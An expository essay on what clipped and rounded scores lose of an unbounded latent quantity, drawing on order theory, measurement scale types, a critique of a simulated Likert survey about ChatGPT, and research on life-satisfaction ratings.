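# What clipped and rounded evaluation scores lose of a continuous, unbounded quantity

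## Ordered scales, and three ways a score can differ from the quantity behind it

An evaluation score is a number that represents how well a system, person or product did at something. Most scores can take only a small set of values. Examples include a grader's mark from 1 to 5, the percentage of correct answers on a test, and the number of failures found in an audit. All of these have a lowest possible value and move in fixed steps, and most also have a highest possible value. The ability, quality or risk behind the score is called the latent quantity because nobody observes it directly. It may be continuous and have no upper or lower limit.

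Suppose two AI systems write a program from the same description, and a grader gives 5 out of 5 to any program that meets all the description's requirements. The first system's program does exactly that, but slowly. The second system's program runs a hundred times faster and also handles inputs the description doesn't mention. Both get a 5, so anyone who sees only the scores will think the systems are equally good. The second program is far better than a 5 requires, and a scale that went up to 10 might have separated the two. Ties can also come from rounding. Two programs of slightly different quality can both get a 4 because the grader can't give half marks, and adding marks above 5 wouldn't separate them.

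Telling such cases apart requires an exact definition of a quantity without ends or steps. Order theory, the branch of mathematics that studies orderings, provides one.

### Dense orders without endpoints

A linear order is an arrangement in which, of any two different elements, one comes before the other. It is dense if another element lies between any two different elements. An endpoint is a least or greatest element. *Math 260A* (Ricketts, 2012), lecture notes from a logic course at the University of California San Diego, gives six axioms for a dense linear order without endpoints. In the axioms, ∀ means "for every", ∃ "there is", ∨ "or", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and → "implies".

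| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Of any two elements, one is less than the other or they are equal | ∀x∀y (x < y ∨ y < x ∨ x = y) |
| Irreflexivity | No element is less than itself | ∀x ¬(x < x) |
| Transitivity | If x is less than y and y is less than z, then x is less than z | ∀x∀y∀z (x < y ∧ y < z → x < z) |
| No least element | Every element has another below it | ∀x∃y (y < x) |
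| No greatest element | Every element has another above it | ∀x∃y (x < y) |
| Density | Between any two different elements lies a third | ∀x∀y (x < y → ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y)) |

The rational numbers (fractions of integers) satisfy all six axioms. Subtracting 1 from a fraction gives a smaller one, adding 1 gives a larger one, and the average of two different fractions is a fraction strictly between them. For example, the average of 4/5 and 5/6 is 49/60. The integers satisfy the first five axioms but are not dense, since no integer lies between 4 and 5. The fractions from 0 to 1, inclusive, are dense but have a least and a greatest element. Neither density nor the absence of endpoints therefore implies the other.

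The real numbers also satisfy the axioms. They are continuous in a stricter sense than density, because any non-empty set of reals with an upper bound has a least upper bound, which is not true of the fractions. But Ricketts derives from the axioms that any sentence using only "<", "=" and the logical symbols above is true of the fractions exactly when it is true of the reals. For questions that can be put in such sentences, the fractions can therefore stand in for a continuous quantity.

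No finite set with anything in it can satisfy all six axioms, and the proof takes two lines. Start at any element and keep moving to a larger one. Transitivity and irreflexivity rule out a return to an element already visited, so in a finite set the climb has to stop, and it stops at a greatest element. Density fails as well once the set has two elements, because two neighbours in the sorted list have nothing between them. (The empty set passes all six, rather uselessly, because every axiom begins with "for every".)

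This applies to any data set. Ten thousand different lengths, measured with perfect precision on a ruler of unlimited length, fail the last three axioms just as ten thousand star ratings do, so failing them is not evidence that a score has lost anything.

### Sampling, clipping and rounding

Three operations can make scores differ from the latent quantity behind them: finite sampling, clipping and rounding. Finite sampling observes only finitely many of the values the quantity could take. Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself, so that different values become equal. With limits of 1 and 5, clip(x) = min(5, max(1, x)). Rounding, also called discretisation or quantisation, replaces every value with the nearest of a few permitted ones, such as the nearest whole number. The three are easy to combine. *Simulating Student Success in the Age of GenAI* (Kayadibi, 2025)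 samples, clips and rounds simulated survey responses in one line of code before a test against the six axioms.

Eight hypothetical AI systems have true qualities ranging from −0.7 to 9.1 on an invented, unbounded scale. The table shows these values after each operation separately, and then after clipping and rounding together.

| Latent value | In a sample of four | Clipped to 1–5 | Rounded to a whole number | Clipped and rounded |
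|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | – | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.3 | – | 2.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.4 | – | 4.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5.8 | – | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 9.1 | 9.1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

The sample omits four systems and keeps the other four in the correct order, without merging any systems. Anyone can still observe the missing ones.

Clipping gives the two best systems the same score, although their values differ by 3.3 units. It raises the lowest value from −0.7 to 1, which is still below 1.2, so that system keeps its rank and loses only its distance from the others. Clipping loses the order of values only when at least two of them lie at or beyond the same limit.

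Whether rounding gives two systems the same score depends on where the rounding boundaries lie as well as on how close the systems are. The systems at 3.6 and 4.4 are 0.8 apart and both score 4, while those at 4.4 and 4.6 are only 0.2 apart but score 4 and 5, because the boundary is at 4.5. With steps of one unit, a one-point difference in score can correspond to a latent difference of anywhere from almost zero to almost two units.

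The eight systems make 28 pairs. Clipping alone ties one pair and rounding alone ties one, but applying both, as in the last column, ties five. For example, the systems at −0.7 and 1.2 score 1 and 1.2 after clipping, −1 and 1 after rounding, and 1 and 1 after both. The systems at 4.6 and 5.8 are also tied only when both operations are applied.

Clipping and rounding affect the order of systems only by creating ties. They never give a larger value a lower score, so if grading is free of error, a system with a higher score is better.

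More data reduces only the error that comes from sampling. A grader could rate the 5.8 system and the 9.1 system a thousand more times and give both a 5 every time, at least if the ratings contain no random variation.

The axioms distinguish clipping from rounding if we apply them to the set of all possible scores, not to the observed sample. Clipping maps the real line onto the closed interval from 1 to 5, which is still dense but has endpoints. Rounding maps the line onto the integers, which have no endpoints and are not dense. Applying both leaves five possible scores, the integers from 1 to 5.

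### Order embeddings

Checking the map from quantity to score is a better test than checking the six axioms. An order embedding is a map f between two orders for which x < y holds exactly when f(x) < f(y). It preserves order and never makes two different elements equal. Copying the exact values of a sample into a list is an order embedding, but clipping or rounding the whole real line is not.

Every finite linear order embeds in the rationals, because we can number its elements 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. Cantor (1895), in *The Founding of the Theory of Transfinite Numbers*, wrote that finite orders "offer no special interest", because all those with the same number of elements are alike. For example, a ranking of eight chess players and a ranking of eight language models are the same order with different labels.

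We can also build the embedding by placing the elements among the fractions one at a time, in any order. This is slower, but it shows why the axioms are useful. Each new element belongs above all those already placed, below all of them, or between two neighbours. The fractions have no endpoints, so there is always room above and below, and they are dense, so there is always room in between. A scale with five marks has no room for a sixth element, and it can run out of room at the third if the first two were placed at 4 and 5 and the third belongs between them.

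Cantor extended this procedure to infinite lists and obtained what is now called Cantor's isomorphism theorem: any two non-empty, countable, dense linear orders without endpoints have the same order. Countable means that the elements can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on. Having the same order means that an order embedding pairs off all the elements of one with all the elements of the other. According to the lecture text *Linear Orders, Discrete, Dense, and Continuous*, every countable dense linear order, with or without endpoints, has the order of the fractions from 0 to 1 with each end either included or left out, which makes four kinds.

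A finite data set can represent the order of a continuous quantity faithfully without being dense itself. Whether it does depends on both the scale and the items being scored. Four systems at 1.2, 2.3, 3.6 and 4.6 get clipped and rounded scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5, with no ties, so the crude score is an order embedding for those four. Adding the systems at 5.8 and 9.1 creates ties, and the score on the same scale is no longer an order embedding. A rating that separated one year's systems may therefore fail to separate the next year's.

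### The open interval

A score's limited range does not by itself cause the loss. The fractions strictly between 0 and 1 have no least element, since halving any of them gives a smaller one. They also have no greatest element, and between any two of them there is another. Cantor proved that they therefore have the same order as all the fractions, negative and positive.

For the real numbers the logistic function does the job explicitly:

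σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718.

As x grows, e^(−x) shrinks towards 0 without reaching it, so σ(x) rises towards 1 without reaching it. As x decreases, σ(x) falls towards 0, again without reaching it. Every number p strictly between 0 and 1 comes from exactly one x, given by x = ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. So σ fits the whole endless line into the open interval from 0 to 1, which excludes both ends, without merging any two points. For ratings, 1 + 4σ(x) fits the line between 1 and 5 in the same way.

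For the two best systems in the table, the logistic function maps 5.8 to 0.99698 and 9.1 to 0.99989, and the inverse formula turns these back into 5.8 and 9.1. Rounded to two decimals, both results become 1.00, a value the logistic function never reaches. The inverse formula then fails because it would have to divide by zero.

With scores rounded to two decimals, every latent value above about 5.3 becomes 1.00. This is ordinary rounding on the bounded scale, but it has the effect of clipping at 5.3 on the unbounded scale behind it. The loss comes from fixed steps and from endpoints that scores actually reach, so the top of a bounded score can flatten out without any rule about a maximum.

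The logistic function changes distances. Moving from 0 to 1 on the latent scale raises σ by 0.23, while moving from 9 to 10 raises it by less than 0.0001. Whether that matters depends on what the numbers were meant to convey.

### Scale types and Likert items

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which recodings of the numbers preserve the information they carry. A nominal scale uses numbers only as labels, as on football shirts, so any one-to-one recoding is allowed. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, carries only order, so any strictly increasing recoding is allowed. On an interval scale, such as Centigrade or Fahrenheit temperature, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity, so only recodings of the form x′ = ax + b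 with a positive are allowed. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero and allows only multiplication by a positive constant. Stevens also specified which statistics are permissible for each type of scale, a rule that statisticians have disputed ever since.

In these terms, the logistic function is a legitimate recoding of an ordinal scale but not of an interval scale. Clipping and rounding are not legitimate on any of the four scale types when they merge values. Even for nominal scales, Stevens forbade assigning "the same numeral to different classes". Calling a five-point rating ordinal means that the step from 4 to 5 may differ in size from the step from 3 to 4. The label doesn't specify how much the underlying quantity varies among items with the same rating.

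Percentages fit poorly into the scheme of nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) point out that even adding a constant to percentages can fail because they have limits at both ends. Adding 5 points to every score, for example, would push a 98 off the scale. They cite a longer list by Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey that includes grades (ordered labels), counted fractions (between 0 and 1), counts (whole numbers from 0 up) and balances (any positive or negative number). On that list, a mark from 1 to 5 is a grade, a percentage correct is a counted fraction, and a number of failures is a count. An unbounded ability would be a balance. Much of the trouble with evaluation scores comes from treating one type of number as another.

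Velleman and Wilkinson also deny that a scale type is a fixed property of the data. Their example is a raffle at a reception, where guests received tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival and ticket 126 won. One guest used 126 as a label when she checked her own ticket, and as a count when she remarked that the room did not seem to hold 126 people. A guest with ticket 56 used only the order of the numbers when he concluded that he had come too early to win.

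How useful a score of 5 out of 5 is also depends on the question. The clipped and rounded column in the table correctly shows whether each of the eight systems has a quality above 4.5, but it can't show which of the top three is best.

Much of the research on coarse ratings concerns surveys, where a Likert item differs from a Likert scale. A Likert item, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, is a single statement with a row of answers, typically five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A Likert scale is properly the sum or average of several such items, usually eight or more, though many people also use the term for a single item. Adding items treats the steps between answers as equal, which an ordinal item does not guarantee, but it also makes the steps finer. Eight items scored from 1 to 5 give totals from 8 to 40, which is 33 possible values instead of five. The total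 still has a minimum and a maximum, so two respondents who strongly agree with all eight statements both score 40, even if one agrees more strongly than the other.

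## A simulated five-point survey tested for density and endpoints

In September 2025 Kayadibi posted a paper that tested a simulated Likert survey against the six axioms for a dense linear order without endpoints. The scores passed three axioms and failed the two on endpoints and the one on density. Kayadibi attributed the endpoint failures mainly to clipping, but the code and numbers printed in the paper show that this explanation is mostly wrong.

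### From ten statements to 30,000 scores

The numbers are based on a trial that enrolled 27 health sciences students at Carleton University in Canada. Students rated the usability of ChatGPT-3.5 on ten statements, each with five possible answers. Kayadibi (2025), in *Quantifying Perception-Based Student Success with Generative AI*, sorted the statements into three themes: "Ease of Use and Learnability" (four statements), "System Efficiency and Learning Burden" (three) and "Perceived Complexity and Integration" (three). These are shortened here to ease of use, efficiency and integration. Answers to negative statements, such as "The system is too complicated", were subtracted from 6 so that a higher number is always more favourable.

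Each theme then needed a mean and a standard deviation, which is the usual measure of spread. Write μᵢ for the average answer to statement i, sᵢ for the standard deviation of the answers to it, and wᵢ = 1/sᵢ² for its weight. The theme's mean m is the weighted average of the μᵢ. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is

s² = M/(M − 1) × Σwᵢ(μᵢ − m)² / Σwᵢ, where M is the number of statements.

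This formula measures how far apart the statements' averages are, not how much the students differ. In the efficiency theme, the three averages are 4.08, 4.25 and 4.08, which gives a standard deviation of only 0.091, while the students' answers to those statements had standard deviations from 0.58 to 0.79. Kayadibi acknowledges that the result is not a spread among respondents, but the simulation uses it as one for 10,000 synthetic students, who therefore agree with each other much more than the real students did.

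For each theme, the code draws 10,000 values from a normal distribution with that theme's mean and standard deviation, clips them to the range from 1 to 5, and rounds them to four decimals. Kayadibi checked the axioms by hand on ten values per theme and then by program on all 10,000. In every theme, irreflexivity, transitivity and comparability held, while "no greatest element", "no least element" and density failed.

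### The reading through Kant and Friedman

Kayadibi treated the failures as "markers of an epistemological boundary", not as faults in the simulation. On this view, finite data can approximate a continuum but never be one, and for Kant we grasp the continuum by constructing it in intuition. To illustrate the contrast, the paper draws a smooth sine curve over a histogram of simulated scores. The curve is not fitted to the scores and peaks at 3, while the scores cluster around 4.1.

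Both the axioms and much of the philosophy come from Michael Friedman's *Kant and the Exact Sciences* (1992). Friedman wanted to explain why Kant thought that geometry needs more than logic. He traced this to the logic Kant had, which dealt with properties of single things, such as "x is long", and could not handle relations between things in the modern way. With k properties, there can be at most 2ᵏ kinds of thing. "Long" and "heavy", for example, allow four. Any consistent set of statements in such a logic is true of some collection of at most 2ᵏ objects, so no such set can require a line to have infinitely many points.

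The density axiom can require infinitely many points because it puts "there is" after "for every". For every two points there is a third between them, which forms new pairs that must also have points between them. Kant had no such formula and, on Friedman's account, represented density by a construction that one can repeat without end, such as halving a line segment and then halving the pieces.

That argument is about what a system of logic can express and doesn't involve sampling. Friedman also makes a remark that is more relevant to the simulation, that a finite collection can satisfy irreflexivity, transitivity and comparability but not all six properties. Kayadibi is right that no finite data set is a continuum and that the failures are expected. But if the failures follow from finiteness, we can't use them to determine what clipping did.

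### How often clipping acts

Kayadibi writes that the endpoint axioms fail because clipping to the range from 1 to 5 creates a minimum and a maximum. How often clipping changes a value depends on how many standard deviations the limits are from the mean. The ease-of-use variable has a mean of 4.1169 and a standard deviation of 0.2709, so the upper limit is (5 − 4.1169) / 0.2709 = 3.26 standard deviations above the mean. A normal draw exceeds that limit with a probability of about 0.00056.

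| Theme | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviations up to 5 | Standard deviations down to 1 | Expected draws above 5, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 4.1169 | 0.2709 | 3.26 | 11.5 | 5.6 |
| Efficiency | 4.1240 | 0.0910 | 9.6 | 34.3 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Integration | 3.7100 | 0.2160 | 6.0 | 12.5 | about 0.00001 |

On average, the integration theme would produce one clipped value in about 85,000 repetitions of the whole simulation. In practice, the efficiency theme would never produce one, and none of the three themes would produce values as low as the lower limit.

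With or without clipping, the scores have a greatest and a least element, because any finite list does. The largest of 10,000 normal draws typically lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is around 4.47 for efficiency and 4.54 for integration, both well below 5. Of the six endpoint failures (a maximum and a minimum for each of three themes), clipping affects only the maximum for ease of use. Without clipping, that maximum would typically be about 5.16 instead of 5, and the axiom would still fail. Every endpoint check also failed in the hand check, although none of its thirty printed values is a 1 or a 5.

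Clipping would probably affect a much larger share of real students' answers than of the simulated ones. The averages for the ten statements lie between 0.95 and 1.84 standard deviations below 5, based on the spread of the students' own answers. Normal draws with those means and spreads would exceed 5 between 3% and 17% of the time, depending on the statement. These figures are rough because the reported spreads come from answers that the five-point scale had already limited and rounded.

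### Why the test can't come out otherwise

The density check in Kayadibi's code removes duplicates, sorts the remaining values and looks for a value strictly between each pair of neighbours, so it fails for any list with at least two different numbers. The endpoint checks fail for any non-empty list. The checks for irreflexivity, transitivity and comparability always pass, because "less than" has those properties for ordinary numbers, whatever they measure.

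So any list with at least two different numbers passes the first three tests and fails the last three. Kayadibi's scores would do the same if we removed the clipping step or the rounding step. If we instead raised the mean for ease of use to 5, clipping would change about 5,000 draws instead of six. A quarter of all pairs of students would then tie at the top, but the six test results would stay the same.

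The code makes matters worse by removing duplicate scores before running most of the checks, because those duplicates are the evidence that clipping or rounding has given different students the same score. Keeping them would not help much, since equal scores satisfy the comparability axiom.

A condition from the philosophy of science suggests that a larger sample or better code wouldn't fix the test. Herbert Simon's *Fit, Finite, and Universal Axiomatization of Theories* (1979) discusses a proposal that theories about observable things should be "irrevocably testable": once some observations have refuted a theory, adding more must not rescue it. Density doesn't meet this condition if a gap in the data counts as a refutation, because more data fills the old gaps and opens new, smaller ones. In the hand check for ease of use, Kayadibi's evidence against density includes the gap between 4.0535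 and 4.0794. In the full simulation, about 375 of the 10,000 draws should fall inside that gap. The largest of the ten values, 4.5447, was the evidence for a greatest element, and about 570 draws should exceed it.

Unlike density and the absence of endpoints, transitivity can be refuted by a few answers. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) explains that each axiom that only makes a claim about all elements rules out some possible observation. If a person says that essay A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, those answers violate transitivity whatever the person says later. Looking for such circles would test whether the person's judgements form an order, but it requires direct comparisons, because circles can't occur once each essay has a number.

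Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2014), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, make the general point precise for economic theories. They define a theory's empirical content as the least restrictive theory that is observationally equivalent to it, and show that axioms ruling out certain combinations of observations capture it. For an order, the forbidden combinations are the circles. Every finite linear order fits inside a dense one without endpoints, so a finite set of comparisons that is free of circles is compatible with both kinds of order. By this standard, the theory of dense orders without endpoints has the same empirical content as the theory of linear orders in general, so no finite set of comparisons can show whether students' opinions are continuous.

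### Counting the pairs that become equal

It is more useful to test whether the map from latent value to score is an order embedding, meaning that a student with a higher latent value always gets a higher score. We can't check this directly in a real survey, but we can in a simulation, because we have the latent values, which are the normal draws before clipping and rounding.

Among the ten printed scores for ease of use, 4.0535 appears twice. With the same random seed but no rounding, the code gives those two students 4.053468 and 4.053472, so rounding to four decimals made two different values equal. This means the scores are not strictly an order embedding of the draws, though a difference of 0.000004 would hardly matter on a five-point scale. The share of all student pairs with tied scores is more informative than whether the scores are an order embedding.

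Rounding to four decimals is far finer than the survey instrument, although Kayadibi describes the two as matching. It allows 40,001 different scores between 1 and 5, while a single statement allows five and a weighted average of four statements allows at most 5⁴ = 625. The next table shows what we should expect if we round the same draws to whole numbers, the only scores possible on a single Likert item.

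| Theme | Tied pairs, four decimals | Students scoring 3 | Students scoring 4 | Students scoring 5 | Tied pairs, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 0.010% | 114 | 9,099 | 787 | 83% |
| Efficiency | 0.031% | 0 | nearly all | 0 or 1 | over 99.99% |
| Integration | 0.013% | 1,655 | 8,344 | 1 | 72% |

About one pair in 10,000 ties for ease of use when scores have four decimals, compared with 83% of pairs when scores are whole numbers. The limit at 5 has almost no effect on this, since a longer scale would change the whole-number score only for draws above 5.5. Extending the scale to 10 would leave the share of ties at 83%, while allowing half marks would reduce it to about 46%.

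The efficiency scores lose almost all their information. In about five runs out of six, rounding would give all 10,000 students a 4, erasing every difference between them. The density check would then pass because a list with only one distinct value has no neighbours to compare. As a result, the scores would satisfy four axioms instead of three.

Rounding can also reverse the order of two averages. Before rounding, efficiency has a higher mean than ease of use, 4.124 against 4.117. After rounding to whole numbers, the expected means are 4.00 for efficiency and 4.07 for ease of use, even though no student scores lower than another student with a lower latent value. The order reverses because the themes have different spreads. In the ease-of-use theme, 787 students score 5 and only 114 score 3, which raises the mean, while in the efficiency theme nearly everyone scores 4.

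### What the simulation can show

The simulation suits these questions because its user can change the mean, spread, limits or step size and count the resulting ties. The results depend on the chosen distribution. Kayadibi notes that normal distributions may fit Likert answers poorly near the top of the scale, and suggests comparing them with alternatives, including models that generate ordinal answers directly. The simulation also draws answers for the three themes independently, whereas a real student who finds ChatGPT easy to use may well find it efficient too.

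The earlier paper's scoring method also carries a practical risk that the axiom test does not detect. It combines the three themes into one "success score" and weights each theme by 1/s², so a theme with a small spread counts for more. Efficiency gets more than three quarters of the total weight because its three averages lie close together. Kayadibi warns that a small spread may come from a ceiling effect, where scores bunch at the highest possible value, and need not mean that the theme is important. The formula gives the theme a high weight in either case. If nearly every student answered 5 to all three statements in a theme, the averages would almost coincide, and the theme that distinguished least between students would dominate the combined score.

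The paper does not discuss AI benchmarks, and its results can't be applied to them. Its data describe students' opinions of a chatbot, not how well the chatbot performs any task. A list of benchmark results would fail the endpoint axioms whether the benchmark separated the systems well or badly, and it would pass the density axiom only if all the systems had the same score. To find out what a benchmark's scores lose, we would need to know how many systems lie beyond its highest score and how the differences between the other systems compare with the steps between possible scores. Kayadibi chose the distribution for the simulation and so has this information, but for real AI systems someone has to estimate it.

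## Life-satisfaction surveys and what an ordinal score permits

Economists who study life satisfaction have tried to estimate how far a bounded rating departs from the quantity behind it. In a typical survey, people answer the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" with a whole number from 0 to 10. Researchers then compare the average answers of different groups, such as people with and without jobs. By averaging, they assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. Nobody knows whether this is true, because satisfaction itself isn't observed.

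### Turning an order into numbers

The ordinal representation theorem states when numbers can represent an order and how freely we can choose them. Numbers can represent any finite order, since we can number its elements in sequence.

An infinite order must also contain a countable set of elements such that, for any x < y in the order, at least one element z of the set satisfies x ≤ z ≤ y. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, trace this condition to Cantor. The real line meets it because there is a fraction between any two real numbers.

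Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives an order that real numbers can't represent. A person would have such an order if they ranked possible lives by health, which varies continuously, and used a yes-or-no factor, such as having a partner, only to break ties. Each level of health then gives two lives with no other life ranked between them. A numbering that preserved this ranking would give the two lives in each pair different numbers, and the intervals for different pairs wouldn't overlap. Each interval would contain a fraction, so each level of health would need its own fraction. This is impossible because there are uncountably many levels of health but only countably many fractions.

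If a numbering f preserves the order, applying any strictly increasing function to f gives another numbering that does too. Every order-preserving numbering can be obtained from f this way. For example, we could number the eleven survey answers 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, or use the squares, 0, 1, 4 and so on up to 100. Both preserve the order of the answers, so the order gives no reason to prefer either.

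### When a recoding reverses an average

Stevens's rule on permissible statistics restricts what we may conclude from such numbers. As *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2022) states it, a conclusion is valid only if it remains true under every recoding that the scale allows. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. Comparisons of averages on an ordinal scale can fail in the same way. Minerals with hardness 2, 3 and 4 have the same average as three minerals with hardness 3, but if we replace each hardness x with 2ˣ, the averages become 9.3 and 8.

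Medians are safer because an increasing recoding keeps the same person in the middle of the ranking. It therefore can't reverse a comparison of two medians, as long as both are actual ratings and not midpoints between two ratings.

Recoding the answers can reverse which of two groups has the higher average. Suppose two groups rate their lives from 1 to 5. In the split group, half answer 1 and half answer 5, for an average of 3.0. In the middle group, four people answer 3 and one answers 4, for an average of 3.2, so the middle group seems more satisfied. Now recode only the 5s, as 10. The answers keep their order, but the split group now has the higher average, 5.5 to 3.2.

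Making one step of the scale larger raises the value assigned to everyone who rated above that step and leaves everyone else's unchanged. A larger step from 4 to 5 therefore raises the value for half of the split group and for nobody in the middle group.

| Step | Split group at or below the lower rating | Middle group at or below the lower rating | Middle share minus split share |
|---|---|---|---|
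| 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

The difference between the split group's average and the middle group's is the sum of each step's size times its number in the last column. If every step is 1, the split group's average is lower by 0.2. If the top step is instead 6, from 4 to 10, the split group's average is higher by 2.3.

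A reversal is possible here because the last column contains both positive and negative numbers, so we can enlarge a step with a positive number until the total turns positive. If every number in the column were zero or positive, with at least one positive, the split group would lead under every strictly increasing recoding. Group A has first-order stochastic dominance over group B when the share of A at or below each rating is never larger than the share of B, and is smaller for at least one rating. A's average is then higher than B's under every strictly increasing recoding, and Larroulet Philippi points out that no weaker condition guarantees this.

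### Bond and Lang's argument

In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that comparisons of mean happiness are not identified, meaning that no number of ratings could settle which group is happier on average without further assumptions. They also argued that for virtually every finding based on such ratings, there is an order-preserving recoding that reverses it.

Even if one town's ratings first-order stochastically dominate another's, its average satisfaction can be lower, because people who give the same answer can differ in satisfaction. Suppose that in town X, 60% of people answer 10 and 40% answer 9, while in town Y the split is 50–50. No order-preserving recoding of the answers can give Y the higher average. But suppose everyone who answers 9 has a true satisfaction of 9, while people who answer 10 have a true satisfaction of 10 in X and 13 in Y, which the scale clips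 to 10. True satisfaction then averages 9.6 in X and 11 in Y.

Goff (2022), in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, gives a formula that shows what would be enough. Let r be the reporting function, the increasing rule that turns happiness into a rating, and suppose for now that everyone uses the same one. Let Q_A(u) be the level of happiness that marks off the least happy share u of group A, so that Q_A(0.5) is the median. Then

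mean rating of A − mean rating of B = ∫₀¹ s(u) × (Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)) du,

where s(u) is the average slope of r between Q_A(u) and Q_B(u), and is never negative. If Q_A(u) is at least Q_B(u) for every u, then A's mean rating can't be lower than B's, whatever r is. If the two curves cross, the sign depends on where r is steep, which researchers don't know. Above the highest answer r is flat, so differences between people who are all beyond it contribute nothing.

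This condition concerns true happiness, but surveys show only the ratings. People may also use different reporting functions. Goff cites a finding by the economist Christopher Barrington-Leigh that people with less formal education more often choose the endpoints or the midpoint of a life-satisfaction scale. Researchers who compare people by education could mistake this habit for a difference in satisfaction.

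Random assignment helps when people use the rating scale differently. Lottery winners and losers should use it in similar ways before the draw. Goff shows that the ratings then identify the direction of winning's effect on happiness, provided that the direction is the same for everyone and winning does not change how people use the scale. If winning makes some people happier and others less happy, the ratings identify neither the average effect nor its sign.

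### Measuring how unequal the steps are

Bond and Lang's argument allows every increasing recoding, including one that puts nearly the whole range of satisfaction between two neighbouring answers. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Kaiser and Lepinteur asked how unequal the steps between answers would have to be to overturn a result, and how unequal they are in practice.

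Their measure, the cost C of a recoding, works as follows. A scale with K answers has K − 1 steps. Divide the size of each step by the total so that the sizes add up to 1, and then calculate

C = (standard deviation of the step sizes) / (√(K − 2) / (K − 1)).

The denominator is the largest possible standard deviation, so C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole range. A recoding with C = 0.1 is as unequal as a weighted average that gives 90% of the weight to equal steps and 10% to a single jump. The measure ignores which steps are large because Kaiser and Lepinteur had no evidence for preferring one shape to another. They reached similar conclusions with two alternative measures.

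In the example of the split and middle groups, recoding 5 as 10 has a cost of 5/9, or about 0.56, but a much milder recoding removes the middle group's lead. Kaiser and Lepinteur's formula for the lowest-cost reversal gives steps of about 0.89, 0.89, 1.08 and 1.13, which make the two averages equal at a cost of only 0.06. Slightly more unequal steps in the same direction put the split group ahead.

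To find out which costs are realistic, they surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States in April 2026. After answering the life-satisfaction question, each person saw a line with a slider for each answer. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed, and respondents moved the others from random starting positions until the distances matched how they had understood the answers. Among the 883 who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average cost was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187), after correcting for people who left sliders near their starting points. About 36% of respondents said they meant the steps to be equal, roughly another third had a cost below 0.2, and very few exceeded 0.5.

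Other methods gave broadly similar results. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units. The difference in average height between people giving neighbouring answers showed the size of each step, and the cost was about 0.14. The same exercise with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. A separate survey asked people directly how large each gap was, and the average was 0.12.

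These averages may overstate the unequal spacing that matters for comparing groups. Before corrections, the average slider positions are nearly equally spaced, scoring about 0.03 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's cost measure. This is partly because random starting positions also average out to equal spacing. Still, it suggests that different people put the wider gaps between different scores, and that a single recoding for everyone would be closer to equal spacing than the typical individual's.

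Kaiser and Lepinteur also tested whether differences hidden within a whole-number answer matter. In a 2024 survey in Britain, people chose a whole number and then marked their exact position on a continuous slider. The researchers estimated how satisfaction varied with age, income, employment and other characteristics, once with the whole numbers and once with the continuous answers. The two sets of estimates differed only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant. In their 2026 survey, too, most continuous answers fell within half a point of the whole number chosen.

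This is good evidence that rounding to whole numbers does little harm in this kind of survey, but it does not show whether clipping does, because the continuous answers also stopped at 0 and 10. A person in town Y with a true satisfaction of 13 would answer 10 on both scales. The slider task has the same limitation, since it fixes the endpoints and gives each answer a single position.

### How many published results reverse

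Kaiser and Lepinteur then applied the measure to published research. They reproduced 73 papers from leading economics journals, with 1,610 regressions and 28,522 coefficients. Each coefficient estimates how much the rating differs with one factor, such as having a job, when the other factors stay the same. They call a result statistically significant if a difference at least as large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when there was no true difference.

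| Change | Under any increasing recoding | Under recodings with C up to about 0.15–0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| A coefficient changes sign | about 60% | about 25% |
| A significant result loses significance | 24% | 15% |
| An insignificant result becomes significant | 60% | 30% |

The figures for significance cover only results that the papers discuss in their text. The figures for sign cover all coefficients, and 81% of those belong to control variables, such as age or household size, that the papers did not print. Many of the sign changes therefore affect coefficients that no conclusion relied on. Almost none of the significant results discussed in the text changed sign under plausible transformations of the response scale.

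Results close to the significance threshold were much more fragile. About 85% of those with an original p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance under a plausible recoding. Of those with an original p-value below 0.001, 95% stayed significant under every increasing recoding.

Life-satisfaction ratings are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size. Kaiser and Lepinteur analyzed 1.2 million answers from a survey in the United States, in which people placed their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. No recoding that keeps the answers in order can reverse the finding that unemployed people rate their lives lower. With equal steps, they estimate that it would take about $226,000 a year to make up for unemployment at the median income of $54,000. Recodings that score up to 0.20 on their measure of departure from equal steps change that amount to anything from $186,000 to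 $312,000. A government can therefore rely on the ratings to learn whether unemployment makes people less satisfied, but it needs to know the size of the steps to put a price on the effect.

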